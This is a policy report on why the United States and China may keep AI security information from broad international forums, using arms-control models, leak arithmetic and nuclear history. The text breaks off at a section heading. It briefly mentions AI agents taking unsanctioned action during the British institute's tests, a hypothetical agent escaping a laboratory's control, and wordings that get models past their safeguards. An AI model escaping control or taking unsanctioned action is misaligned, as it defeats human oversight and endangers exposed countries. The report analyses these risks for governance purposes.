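# Why the leading AI powers may resist discussing AI and national security with other countries, and what that means for international AI safety talks

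## Which states lead in AI, what they keep secret, and where governments meet

International talks on AI safety are official and unofficial meetings where governments and experts discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. These include models that help people make weapons or break into computer systems, and models that act against the wishes of the people running them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies in the United States and China build most of the strongest models, but that the risks are worldwide. The talks therefore depend on facts that two governments and a few companies hold. One view is that the two governments have national security reasons to keep such facts from the rest of the world, so large international meetings can do little about catastrophic risk.

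The United States has pursued some cooperation with China on AI safety while rejecting global governance of AI. On 10 November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington and Beijing had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, and that he expected them to compare methods of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later President Donald Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would not allow regulation to hold AI back. Reports differ on his wording. CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026) has "globalist regulation", while IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on the White House press pool, has "robust regulation".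 Only the CBS wording is about rules made abroad. But the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already said "We totally reject global governance of AI" in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

So Washington was ready to warn its main rival. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported that in early September Bessent had said "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. Within two weeks he was calling for "more transparency between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). A government can consistently want warnings while refusing rules, but that doesn't explain why Washington would build the alert channel with one rival rather than in a body where every exposed country could receive the warnings.

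### Leading and non-leading states

A leading state is one with jurisdiction over companies that train the most capable AI models. In 2026, the leading states are the United States and China. Every other state is non-leading, however wealthy or skilled in AI it is. A middle power is a non-leading state with substantial economic, technical or diplomatic influence, such as France, Japan, India or Canada.

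Schwab and colleagues make a similar distinction using a numerical threshold. They count a jurisdiction as hosting no frontier developer if no company headquartered there had, by 30 July 2026, trained a model at the threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations set in California's Senate Bill 53. France and Canada are their boundary cases, because Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, though outside estimates put both companies below the threshold. One very large training run could put France above it. Training computation is also only a rough measure of what a model can do, so the threshold is a less precise test than it seems.

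Britain is harder to place because Google DeepMind, one of the world's major laboratories, has its head office in London, but Britain still belongs with the non-leading states. DeepMind is owned by an American company, and ownership matters when a government decides who may use a model. In 2026 the Trump administration barred non-Americans from the latest models of Anthropic, an American developer, on national security grounds. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes the dispute this order caused at that June's G7 summit. Britain does know an unusual amount about frontier models for a non-leading state, because its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests them for dangerous abilities. But the American government has more control over who can use them.

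The Netherlands and Taiwan are difficult to classify. Dutch machines print the patterns on advanced chips and Taiwanese factories make the chips, but neither place trains leading models. This report counts both as non-leading because their role in chip production gives them little insight into what the newest models can do, although it does give them bargaining power. The United States seeks cooperation from both. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supplies of chips, AI and rare earths, and Taiwan endorsed its principles in a separate statement. Taiwan has no seat at the United Nations, so it is absent from the broadest international forum.

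### What a leading state might hold back

Security-sensitive information means facts about AI whose release could help an attacker, expose a weakness or reveal how strong a state is. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), an issue brief on dialogues between American and Chinese experts, distinguishes two ways such facts can do damage. Proliferation is the spread of knowledge that helps others build dangerous AI capabilities, as when a training method leaks. Capability disclosure, such as a leaked test score, shows rivals how strong or weak a country's AI is without helping them build it.

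Safety research can proliferate too. Guest and Williams give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. This makes the model easier to steer, and therefore both safer and more useful to whoever runs it, including an army.

The facts in question fall into six classes.

| Class | Example | What a rival or attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
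| Capability levels | Which models the US government designates as "covered frontier models", under a process that Tanner and colleagues describe as classified | A measure of American strength |
| Vulnerabilities that models discover | A flaw that a model finds in widely used software before anyone has fixed it | A way into every computer that runs the software |
| Weaknesses in safeguards | A form of words that gets a model to give help it should refuse | The model's dangerous abilities, without having to build or steal it |
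| Model weights and their protection | The defences around the servers that store a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training | A route to copying the whole model |
| Incidents | The nineteen cases in which AI agents took unsanctioned action during the British institute's tests, which Schwab and colleagues cite | Clues to what the agents can do and where controls failed |
| Military uses | Which missions or weapons depend on a particular model | A target, and a guide to planning around it |

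Sensitive information is not always kept secret. The British institute published its nineteen cases in July 2026, and two leading developers published similar accounts that month. Military uses are probably the most secret. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) finds that states and developers both have weak incentives to disclose, since states hesitate to reveal where they deploy AI and developers face commercial and contractual pressure to keep failures quiet. As a result, "the most consequential deployments are the least visible".

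One safety test result can belong to several of these classes at once. Suppose a testing institute finds that a new model can break into a common type of industrial control system with no human help. Power station operators in every country need to know soon, because other models may shortly be able to do the same. Military planners will treat the same finding as evidence of how powerful a weapon the model could be. Guest and Williams describe three ways in which disclosing the finding could hurt the country that does so. Rivals who know of a strength can spend money on countering it or choose a strategy that avoids it. If the finding exposes a weakness, such as fragile AI systems in critical infrastructure, rivals can target it. And rivals who are less unsure of what they face may act more boldly.

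*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for frontier AI, considers the same problem from the defenders' side. A model's ability to find software flaws and write code that exploits them is a reason to restrict it, but allied defenders need that ability too. The level of detail in a disclosure matters, because a statement that a model passed a test reveals a capability, while the full record of how it did so may reveal a method. Some participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise wanted to distinguish what developers should tell the public from what they should tell only institutions and evaluators. A test report could be divided in a similar way.

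Guest and Williams note that states have sometimes made their relations more stable by revealing capabilities on purpose; their concern is limited to unintended disclosure. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, proposes that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their internal systems have become. Each could then judge whether the other was close to building something catastrophic.

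### Where governments meet

A bilateral channel is a standing line of communication between two governments, which can keep what they share through it private. The American-Chinese alert arrangement is meant to be such a channel.

A restricted forum admits only chosen states. The best-known example is the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. A newer one is Pax Silica, which had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026. At the G7 summit in Évian, France, leaders had a working lunch with executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Tanner and colleagues list incident sharing among the summit's main AI subjects, so a restricted forum can discuss at least some security matters.

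A broad forum is open to all or most states. The United Nations held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states could attend, alongside companies, academics and civil society. The United States took part at working level. Its speaker, a senior adviser from the White House science office, talked about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

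The series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 has never fitted neatly into either group. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) proposed splitting it into a core group of countries and leading companies to handle the governance of advanced AI, and a wider group to discuss AI in the public interest. Their suggested criteria for the core group included national AI capabilities, jurisdiction over the developers of the best systems, and expert talent, so the states with the most information to share would be in the smaller group.

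Experts who do not speak for their governments also meet, in what diplomats call track II dialogue. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes it as a way to explore ideas that governments may be unable or unwilling to discuss in public, and gives recurring meetings between American and Chinese experts as an example. If some officials attend unofficially, it is usually called track 1.5. Guest and Williams think a participant in these dialogues might reveal information deliberately, to build trust, or might give away capability levels just by discussing which research areas a company is funding.

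### The claim, in five premises

The view that security secrets hold back international talks is really a chain of five premises:

1. Facts about advanced AI have security value for the state that holds them.
2. Sharing those facts widely is costly, because every further recipient adds a chance of leaks or misuse.
3. Non-leading states can give too little in return to cover that cost.
4. Leading states therefore withhold the facts from them.
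5. Broad forums are weaker against catastrophic risk as a result.

Some proposals for AI treaties already lean toward having few parties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would make the United States and China the first members of a governing council and leave room for others with power or specific leverage over AI development. It argues that limiting the number of parties keeps the agreement responsive and flexible.

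At least some of these facts clearly have security value, but the harm from sharing them may depend on who receives them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives several reasons why a state might refuse to cooperate on safety: the work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up with the leader, touch on other strategic technologies, or give someone an opening to do harm. These are mostly reasons for keeping information from rivals. Based on them alone, we would expect Washington to share information more readily with Canada than with China.

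The channel with Beijing makes sense only if China can offer something that most countries cannot, perhaps early warning of an accident in a Chinese laboratory or an assurance that a strange event is not an attack. Bessent said the aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The argument therefore depends heavily on what each country can offer in return. It can be challenged on that point, because some non-leading states make indispensable equipment and at least one runs a serious testing institute.

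Withholding is also hard to observe, because when a meeting passes over a subject, an outsider cannot tell whether a government held something back, had nothing to report, or was never asked. A forum may also be weak for reasons unrelated to information. Chatham House, the British policy institute, points out that most international institutions cannot enforce anything against powerful states and companies, and that they lack the speed and technical capacity to keep up with AI. It adds that the UN's habit of deciding by consensus pulls agreements towards what the least willing members will accept. A UN dialogue would face these problems even if governments shared all their secrets, so supporting the claim requires cases in which missing information was the problem.

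### Rival explanations

Dislike of outside regulation may be enough to explain American conduct, even without a wish to protect secrets. In New Delhi, Kratsios said that AI governance "must be local" and complained that forums such as the UN dialogue maintain "a general atmosphere of fear". His stated objections did not include protecting secrets. If dislike of regulation is the main motive, Washington should be fairly relaxed about broad meetings that impose no rules, and there is some sign that it is. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* records that the United States joined 91 countries and organisations in signing the summit's declaration. The explanation fits China less well, because China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization of its own, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in July 2026.

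Companies hold many of the facts about AI and keep secrets for commercial reasons, so governments may not have the information to share with other countries. An American executive order of June 2026 allows developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, but does not require them to. If company secrecy is the real obstacle, information is likely to be scarce in bilateral channels and restricted forums as well as at the UN.

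Domestic politics may also explain why a country resists talks. The United States refused to sign the statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, many observers attributed the refusal partly to the statement's language on diversity and inclusivity, which reveals no secrets. Trump has also resisted calls to slow AI development, arguing that slowing down would help China catch up. That position is aimed at voters and companies at home as much as at foreign governments. If domestic politics is the explanation, a country's stance should shift when its government changes, even if its secrets stay the same.

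Non-leading states may also prefer to discuss other topics. In the consultations before the UN dialogue, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, computing and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. Schwab and colleagues also note that many governments are more concerned with getting a fair share of AI's benefits. A forum with those priorities might give catastrophic risk little time even if the leading states were willing to discuss it. But non-leading states do not all want the same agenda. Britain refused to sign the Paris statement too, partly because the text did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". Soon afterwards it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and, as Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* reported, dropped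 bias and freedom of expression from the institute's work.

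## What formal models say about sharing secrets with few or many states

Political scientists and economists have built mathematical models of when a state gains by revealing what it knows about a weapon or a dangerous technology. Most of these models have two players who are serious competitors, so they fit Washington's dealings with Beijing better than its dealings with the other 191 members of the United Nations. Extending them to a large group takes some extra arithmetic, and the results support the claim about security secrets only for some kinds of facts.

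### Enough openness to reveal cheating, but not too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why two states that arm against each other seldom agree to limit their arms, when a deal could give them the same balance for less money. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret, but a state can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman therefore ask why states refuse inspectors.

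In their model, state A wants to stop state B from acquiring a new weapon. In each round, A either takes a costly step against B, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up, or offers to settle their disputes. B decides whether to allow monitoring, whether to accept the offer, and whether to work secretly on the weapon. The secret work succeeds only some of the time. When it fails, A has some chance of noticing it, and a better chance if B has allowed monitoring. Without a deal, B refuses monitoring and works on the weapon. Under a deal, B does not work on the weapon, and A rewards it out of what both states save.

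B keeps its word only if cheating doesn't pay. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the condition is:

S × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] ≥ λG − k

Here S is the value the deal saves, λ is the chance that one round of secret work succeeds, and τ is the chance that A detects work that has not yet succeeded. G is how much better off B would be with the weapon than under punishment, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is its expected profit from cheating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that S is 10, λ is 10%, G is 60 and k is 1. B's expected profit is then 5, and A must be able to detect unfinished work at least 44% of the time. If G were 30, a detection rate of 11% would be enough.

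So a deal needs a minimum level of transparency. It also has a maximum, because inspectors who come to count missiles also see the guards, the radars and the state of the roads. If B reveals too much, A would do better to use that knowledge against B than to keep the deal. Formally, the maximum is the level at which the most A could gain by exploiting the inspections, plus the most B could gain by expelling the inspectors and arming, equals the total value the two have to divide. A deal that relies on inspection can exist only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. This is the transparency-security trade-off. If A's spies and satellites already provide the minimum, B doesn't need to open up and the trade-off doesn't arise.

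In this model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether B was arming, however strong the temptation to cheat. A would learn of any cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal. Distrust alone therefore cannot prevent an agreement, but the other information that inspectors learn can.

These results assume that monitoring costs nothing to run and never produces a false alarm, that each state acts as a single calculating agent, and that there are only two states. Coe and Vaynman find similar results when both states can arm.

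Their historical cases illustrate the trade-off. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because battleships took years to build in open yards where spies could count them. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, which Britain refused, partly because they would reveal how far its stocks of war material had run down. A state may hide such weakness from its friends as well as its enemies. British ministers worried that France, a friendly state, would doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

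In Iraq after 1991, the office that concealed Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also protected his life. Inspecting it thoroughly would have helped the American campaign to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is why Iraq obstructed inspectors even after suspending its programmes. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had a better outcome. The United States dropped its demand for inspections "anytime anywhere" and proposed installing a sensor at one Soviet factory to recognise banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones.

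The arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of all military spending over two centuries, but the trade-off may explain only part of that spending. Coe and Vaynman also chose the settings for their variety, so we can't infer from them how often the trade-off prevents a deal. The Iraqi case also depends on the claim that Saddam would have admitted the inspectors if they had posed no danger to him.

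With more than two states, the trade-off probably gets worse. Each additional government that reads the inspection reports could harm B, but adds little to the chance of catching B cheating. The most transparency B can safely accept therefore falls, while the least needed to detect cheating stays the same. One solution is a third party that sees everything and reports only whether B is complying. Coe and Vaynman point out that this works only if both sides trust the monitor to be impartial and to keep spies out. They also relate their trade-off to the disclosure dilemma, in which a state that proves another has cheated may lose its means of detecting future cheating.

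### Why AI is a hard case

The size of the trade-off varies with the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) classifies 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian versions and how widely armies and economies use them. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two versions look alike, and a close look reveals a great deal about other things when the technology is widely used.

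| | Few uses | Uses throughout the armed forces and economy |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian versions easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| Military and civilian versions hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: intrusive inspections, which reveal little about other forces | Cyber weapons, drones and satellites: almost no agreements |

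Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand cell a "dead zone". Among its five technologies they found one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. The superpowers' talks on anti-satellite weapons show both difficulties. The Soviet Union kept asking the United States to include the Space Shuttle among the banned weapons, and American officials could not find a way to prove that it was harmless. Inspection might have settled this, but in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the disclosures involved could create an unacceptable risk.

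Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone. An inspector might need access to a system's inner workings to tell whether it was military, and similar systems would be running in factories, banks and headquarters. This is a forecast, since AI is not one of the technologies they coded. It also concerns agreements to limit AI, which require proof, whereas a warning that an accident has happened requires much less proof. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states manage behaviour instead of capabilities by watching for effects, though states can then respond only after the damage is done. Incident notification fits this advice, but the recipient cannot know which incidents the sender left out.

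### The arithmetic of leaks

Suppose a government tells a secret to n other governments, and each independently leaks it with probability p. The chance that none of them leaks it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The values of p below are illustrative.

| Recipients | p = 0.1% | p = 2% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |
| 6 (the rest of the G7) | 0.6% | 11% | 47% |
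| 10 | 1% | 18% | 65% |
| 192 (the rest of the UN) | 17% | 98% | almost 100% |

If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking a secret, a leak becomes more likely than not once there are 35 recipients. The result is very sensitive to that chance. Telling every UN member state at 0.1% is about as safe as telling ten governments at 2%.

Leaks are often not independent. If all 192 governments read a notice on one UN server, a single break-in exposes it, so most of the risk depends on that server's security, however many people log in. If leaks were perfectly correlated, the chance of a leak would stay at 2% for any number of recipients. The inspections in Iraq had a similar weak point, because an intelligence service could learn a great deal by getting its people into one international body.

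Some recipients are also more likely to leak than others. If nine governments each leak with a probability of 0.5% and a tenth government leaks with a probability of 15%, the chance of a leak is about 19%, close to the figure for ten governments at 2%. Leaving out the tenth government reduces it to about 4%. A government that understood this would worry less about the size of a group than about its worst members, and it might be willing to tell forty well-run states but not a group of five that includes a careless one. However, the probability that each recipient leaks, p, may rise with the number of recipients, n. Investigators find it harder to trace a leak when thousands of officials have read the same document, which could make each official less careful.

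The formula also leaves out who learns the secret and when. For example, a leaked description of a software flaw does little harm once everyone has installed the fix.

### Why a government might still tell its rival

If Washington tells Beijing a secret, its main rival is certain to know it, which is worse than any risk in the table. By this calculation, telling Beijing is still safer than telling the UN, because Beijing is one recipient rather than 192.

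A fuller account separates two kinds of harm. Let V be the value of what the recipients do or reveal in return, D the damage they can do themselves with the fact, P the chance of a leak and L the damage if it leaks further. Sharing makes sense when:

V > D + P × L

For a friendly government, D is usually close to zero, so the leak term matters most. For a rival, D is certain and may be large, so the inequality holds only if the sender cuts the content until D is small or the rival's response is valuable enough to outweigh the damage. A workable channel between rivals probably needs both. For example, the United States could tell China that an AI agent has escaped from a laboratory's control and that no government sent it. The message would reveal an embarrassing failure but not how to build the agent. China could respond by isolating the affected computers or holding back a retaliatory attack.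 Few other governments could prevent as much harm with one decision.

This makes it harder to claim that security secrets explain silence in broad forums. If Washington can safely send a message to Beijing, how much it loses by letting Brazil read it too depends on what the message reveals. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* similarly argues that the risk depends on the specific area of cooperation. Disclosing a capability does most of its damage when the main rival learns of it, so further recipients add little. Proliferation, however, gets worse with every recipient, because criminals and small states can use an attack method that China may already have. Fear of leaks can therefore explain why a government would keep an unrepaired software flaw or a way round a model's safeguards to a very small circle. But it is a poor explanation for withholding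 from third countries a bare incident warning that Beijing has already received, especially if the escaped agent might be running on their computers. Explaining that requires some further reason, such as the low value of what those countries can offer in return.

### Bargaining with two states or with 193

Reciprocity is easier to enforce between two governments than among many. If Beijing stops reporting incidents, Washington can stop too, and Beijing loses information it wants. The threat is weaker in a body of 193 members. Washington could punish one member for not reporting only by withholding its own reports from everyone or by taking that member off the distribution list. Most members would also have no comparable incidents to report. If a small state does have something useful to offer, a leading state can trade for it privately.

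Agreement is also harder in a large group when everyone has a veto, because small differences in preference add up. If each of 193 governments would independently accept a draft with 99% probability, the chance that all would accept it is about 14%. The real odds are better than that because governments do not decide independently, and many follow a bloc or a patron.

Under majority voting, the two leading states have no veto and only two of 193 votes, so they have to worry that evidence of danger in their systems would help the majority argue for constraints on them. A leading state could then have good reason to withhold a fact that attackers couldn't use to do harm, more to avoid regulation than to protect security.

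The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how wider participation can change a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) recounts that by the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a ban on transferring nuclear weapons technology to states without it. Other countries objected that the draft would permanently divide the world into haves and have-nots. Washington and Moscow began revising it in the second half of 1967, and the final treaty promised access to civilian nuclear technology and included a commitment on eventual disarmament. The superpowers had to make concessions to the larger group, but in return they got a treaty that most of the world eventually joined, which they could not have achieved by themselves.

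Coe and Vaynman modeled this arrangement in an earlier article, *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). Their model combines two common views of the treaty, as a grand bargain that most states accept willingly and as a cartel that the strong impose on the weak. In it, some states will not give up the bomb unless the superpowers act together to coerce them, but coercion is practical only if most states comply voluntarily. Coe and Vaynman argue that early proliferation gave the two rivals a reason to collude by disrupting relations within their own alliances.

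The model applies only if both leading powers prefer that even their friends lack the weapon. If Washington and Beijing took that view of some AI capability, they might coordinate privately while offering other countries benefits in a broad forum. They would then keep secrets from third countries as part of the policy, regardless of the risk of leaks. But they would still need the broad forum, because they could enforce compliance on the remaining states only if most states complied willingly.

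### When sharing slows a race

The models discussed so far treat sharing knowledge mainly as a disadvantage, but in Stafford and Trager's model a state can share it in exchange for greater safety. Two states accumulate knowledge of ordinary AI, and at some unknown point the next discovery produces a transformative system that gives its owner a lasting advantage. Research also causes occasional accidents that hurt both states. The leader can share some of its discoveries, and the laggard can agree to stop researching.

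In the cooperative outcome, the leader passes on one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so its lead over the laggard stays constant. If either side breaks the deal, the race resumes for good. Under the deal, the leader is sure to reach the transformative system first, the laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

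When ordinary AI is moderately valuable and the final prize is large, cooperation can fail if the laggard is either too close to the leader or too far behind. In one numerical example, the deal works when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the laggard is only one behind, it would rather race, and if it is three or more behind, it poses too little threat for the leader to buy it off. Simple payments can fail where sharing works, because a laggard that takes money falls further behind each year, until the leader no longer has a reason to pay. Shared knowledge preserves the laggard's ability to start racing again.

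This changes the premise that non-leading states have too little to offer. A middle power with a serious AI programme can promise not to race, but most UN members have no such programme, so the same promise from them is worth nothing. The model has one exception, which is that the leader may share however large the gap if accidents in the laboratories of a state far behind would do everyone enough harm. Fear of accidents abroad would then be a reason to spread safety knowledge widely.

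The result depends on generous assumptions. The model assumes that there are only two players, and that knowledge the leader has already tested carries no accident risk for the laggard and does not leak to third parties. In the basic version, each side also sees what the other does, although Stafford and Trager find that deals can survive under some conditions when the laggard can research in secret or the leader can hide its discoveries. Their nuclear example is also disputed. They cite research suggesting that civilian nuclear assistance made states more likely to pursue weapons, and a historian who denies that the treaty was a bargain that traded technology for restraint.

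*Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states deploy risky technologies, gives another reason for caution. When the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard deploys the technology only if it catches up with the leader. Help that closes the gap could therefore lead the laggard to deploy it too.

### When knowing a rival's progress raises the risk

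*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that information about capabilities can be dangerous. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between zero and a ceiling, μ, and chooses a safety level between zero and one. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner causes a disaster with a probability of one minus its safety level. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of one, a team regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

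The model covers three situations, in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's. For two teams with maximum enmity and μ = 2, the risk of disaster is 0%, 33% and 42% respectively. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so a reckless team wins only if both teams are weak. When everybody's capability is public, the leader cuts corners on safety whenever the other team is close behind, which happens more often than both teams being weak. But the ranking can reverse. With enmity at 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is about 56% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know everyone's.

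A slightly better team always wins in this model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax that assumption for a race between two states. They add a number, m, for how decisive a small lead is, and state i wins with probability

e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))

where k is a state's capability minus its safety. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and almost certainty if m is 60. Cutting corners is tempting only when it noticeably improves the odds. In their main numerical example, public information is more dangerous than private information above an m of about 6 and safer below it. Publicity lets states discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are neck and neck and race harder. The second effect wins out only when small leads matter a great deal.

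Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War examples. Soviet boasts about missiles, made without public evidence, convinced American planners that they were far behind. But by 1961 the United States had built 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union 4. The launch of Sputnik, a public demonstration by a close rival, also started a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues use only one historical case for each combination of secrecy and gap, so the cases illustrate the theory but don't test it. They also admit that m is hard to quantify, although they expect it to rise as researchers become surer of what works.

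Both models concern capability disclosure between racers. They don't cover warnings about accidents, and they give no role to states that are exposed to a disaster but aren't in the race. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a disaster hurts all states equally, but only the racers make decisions. Telling Kenya how strong an American AI system is would change nothing in either model unless China then found out. The models suggest that two closely matched rivals might sensibly exchange warnings while withholding their test scores, and that withholding the scores could sometimes make everyone safer.

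### Predictions that separate the explanations

Almost all of these theories are consistent with leading states saying little in a large meeting, so silence at the UN is weak evidence for any of them. Their predictions differ more for other settings.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of leaks and misuse | Leading states share less as a group grows, even among friends and even when it makes no rules. They share more once a fact loses its value to attackers | They withhold facts that would be harmless if leaked |
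| Too little offered in return | States with useful data, equipment or testing skill learn more than others in the same forum | States with much to offer learn no more than the rest |
| Collusion between leading states | Washington and Beijing jointly press others to forgo a capability and offer benefits to those that do | One of them helps others acquire it |
| Dislike of outside regulation | Leading states speak freely in large meetings without power and are guarded in small ones that could make rules | They are silent where no rule could follow |
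| Company secrecy | Governments have little to share anywhere, and share more after a law makes companies report | Governments hold the facts and still withhold them |
| Domestic politics | Practice changes with the government while the technology and the partners stay the same | Practice survives a change of government |
| Other priorities among non-leading states | Leading states answer when others ask about catastrophic risk | They refuse specific requests |

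The first two rows together make up the claim about security secrets. The most useful evidence would come from facts that states have a strong reason to withhold under one motive, fear of leaks or dislike of regulation, but not the other. An unrepaired flaw in hospital software would help attackers but gives little support to any particular AI treaty. If fear of leaks explains the silence, leading states should tell few people about the flaw but be fairly willing to publish a summary of past accidents with no technical detail. If dislike of regulation explains it, they should be more reluctant to publish the summary, because it would strengthen the case for rules.

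Changes over time can help too, although they are harder to interpret. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), Vaynman argues in a recent book that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control between adversaries possible. Domestic politics might therefore explain why a new channel opens after a change of leader, even if the information shared through it is secret. Repairing a software flaw allows a clearer comparison, because the flaw becomes less useful to attackers while the government, the companies and the forum stay the same. If officials describe the flaw to a broad forum only after the repair, fear of misuse is the most likely reason for the delay.

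## What the nuclear powers told each other and what they told everyone else

Since 1945, states with nuclear weapons have repeatedly had to decide what to tell allies, rivals and everyone else about the technology. Historians can now read many of the internal papers behind those decisions and compare a government's private reasons for secrecy with its public ones, which nobody can yet do for AI. In a few cases, the recipient's position changed while the information stayed much the same, which helps distinguish fear of leaks from other motives for secrecy.

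### How Britain lost American secrets and got them back

British scientists helped to design the first atomic bombs at Los Alamos, the American wartime laboratory in New Mexico. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had agreed in 1943 to pool their countries' atomic work, and in 1944 to continue after the defeat of Japan. Few members of Congress knew of these promises when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act created a class of "restricted data", which covered weapon design, the production of fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that explodes in a bomb) and its use for power. The Act prohibited exchanges with other countries even on industrial uses until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards were in place, and it made no exception for Britain, which already knew many of the secrets.

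Fear of leaks was a real motive for the cut-off. While Congress was considering the bill, police in London arrested Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. In early 1950 Klaus Fuchs, whom Britain had sent to Los Alamos, confessed to doing the same, and talks on restoring the exchange collapsed. Britain still tested its own bomb in October 1952.

In July 1958 Congress allowed the president to share weapon designs with an ally that had made "substantial progress" in developing nuclear weapons, and the United States and Britain signed an agreement within days. Fear of leaks can't have decided the matter, because it should have made Britain's chances worse in 1958 than in 1946. Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957, so it had data and ideas to trade. The most serious harm from sharing had also gone, because Britain was already a nuclear power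 and American designs could no longer make it one. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had made Washington keener to pool research with allies too, and these changes came too close together for their effects to be cleanly separated.

France tested its first bomb in 1960 but got no comparable agreement, partly because American officials distrusted its security. To get one, a country apparently needed both something to trade and a reputation for keeping secrets.

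### Warnings between rivals

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a telegraph link that ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. The countries along the route carried the messages but could not read them. The encryption machines were a Norwegian commercial model, so neither superpower had to show the other its own ciphers.

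Neither side had to send anything over the hotline. It was useful when one side could see an event but not the reason for it. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft heading for the area were going to help the ship. Soviet forces might well have seen the aircraft anyway, so the message revealed little except their purpose.

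An agreement of September 1971 also required each superpower to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Each had to report immediately any unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems if they could create such a risk, and to announce in advance any missile launch beyond its own territory towards the other. France and Britain made similar agreements with Moscow in 1976 and 1977.

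The countries most exposed to an accident had no part in the 1971 agreement. In January 1968, an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland and scattered plutonium over the ice. Denmark, which governed Greenland, had no missiles that could start a war by mistake, so a warning to Copenhagen could not have prevented one. Secrecy also mattered, because Denmark did not allow nuclear weapons on its territory and the crash exposed flights that Washington had not wanted to discuss publicly. The United States generally refused to confirm or deny where its nuclear weapons were, and that policy would be hard to reconcile with a general duty to report accidents.

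The superpowers therefore chose which countries to inform based on which ones could retaliate. The AI incident channel between Washington and Beijing also has only two parties, but an escaped AI agent could do damage in countries that cannot retaliate.

### What other states won in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

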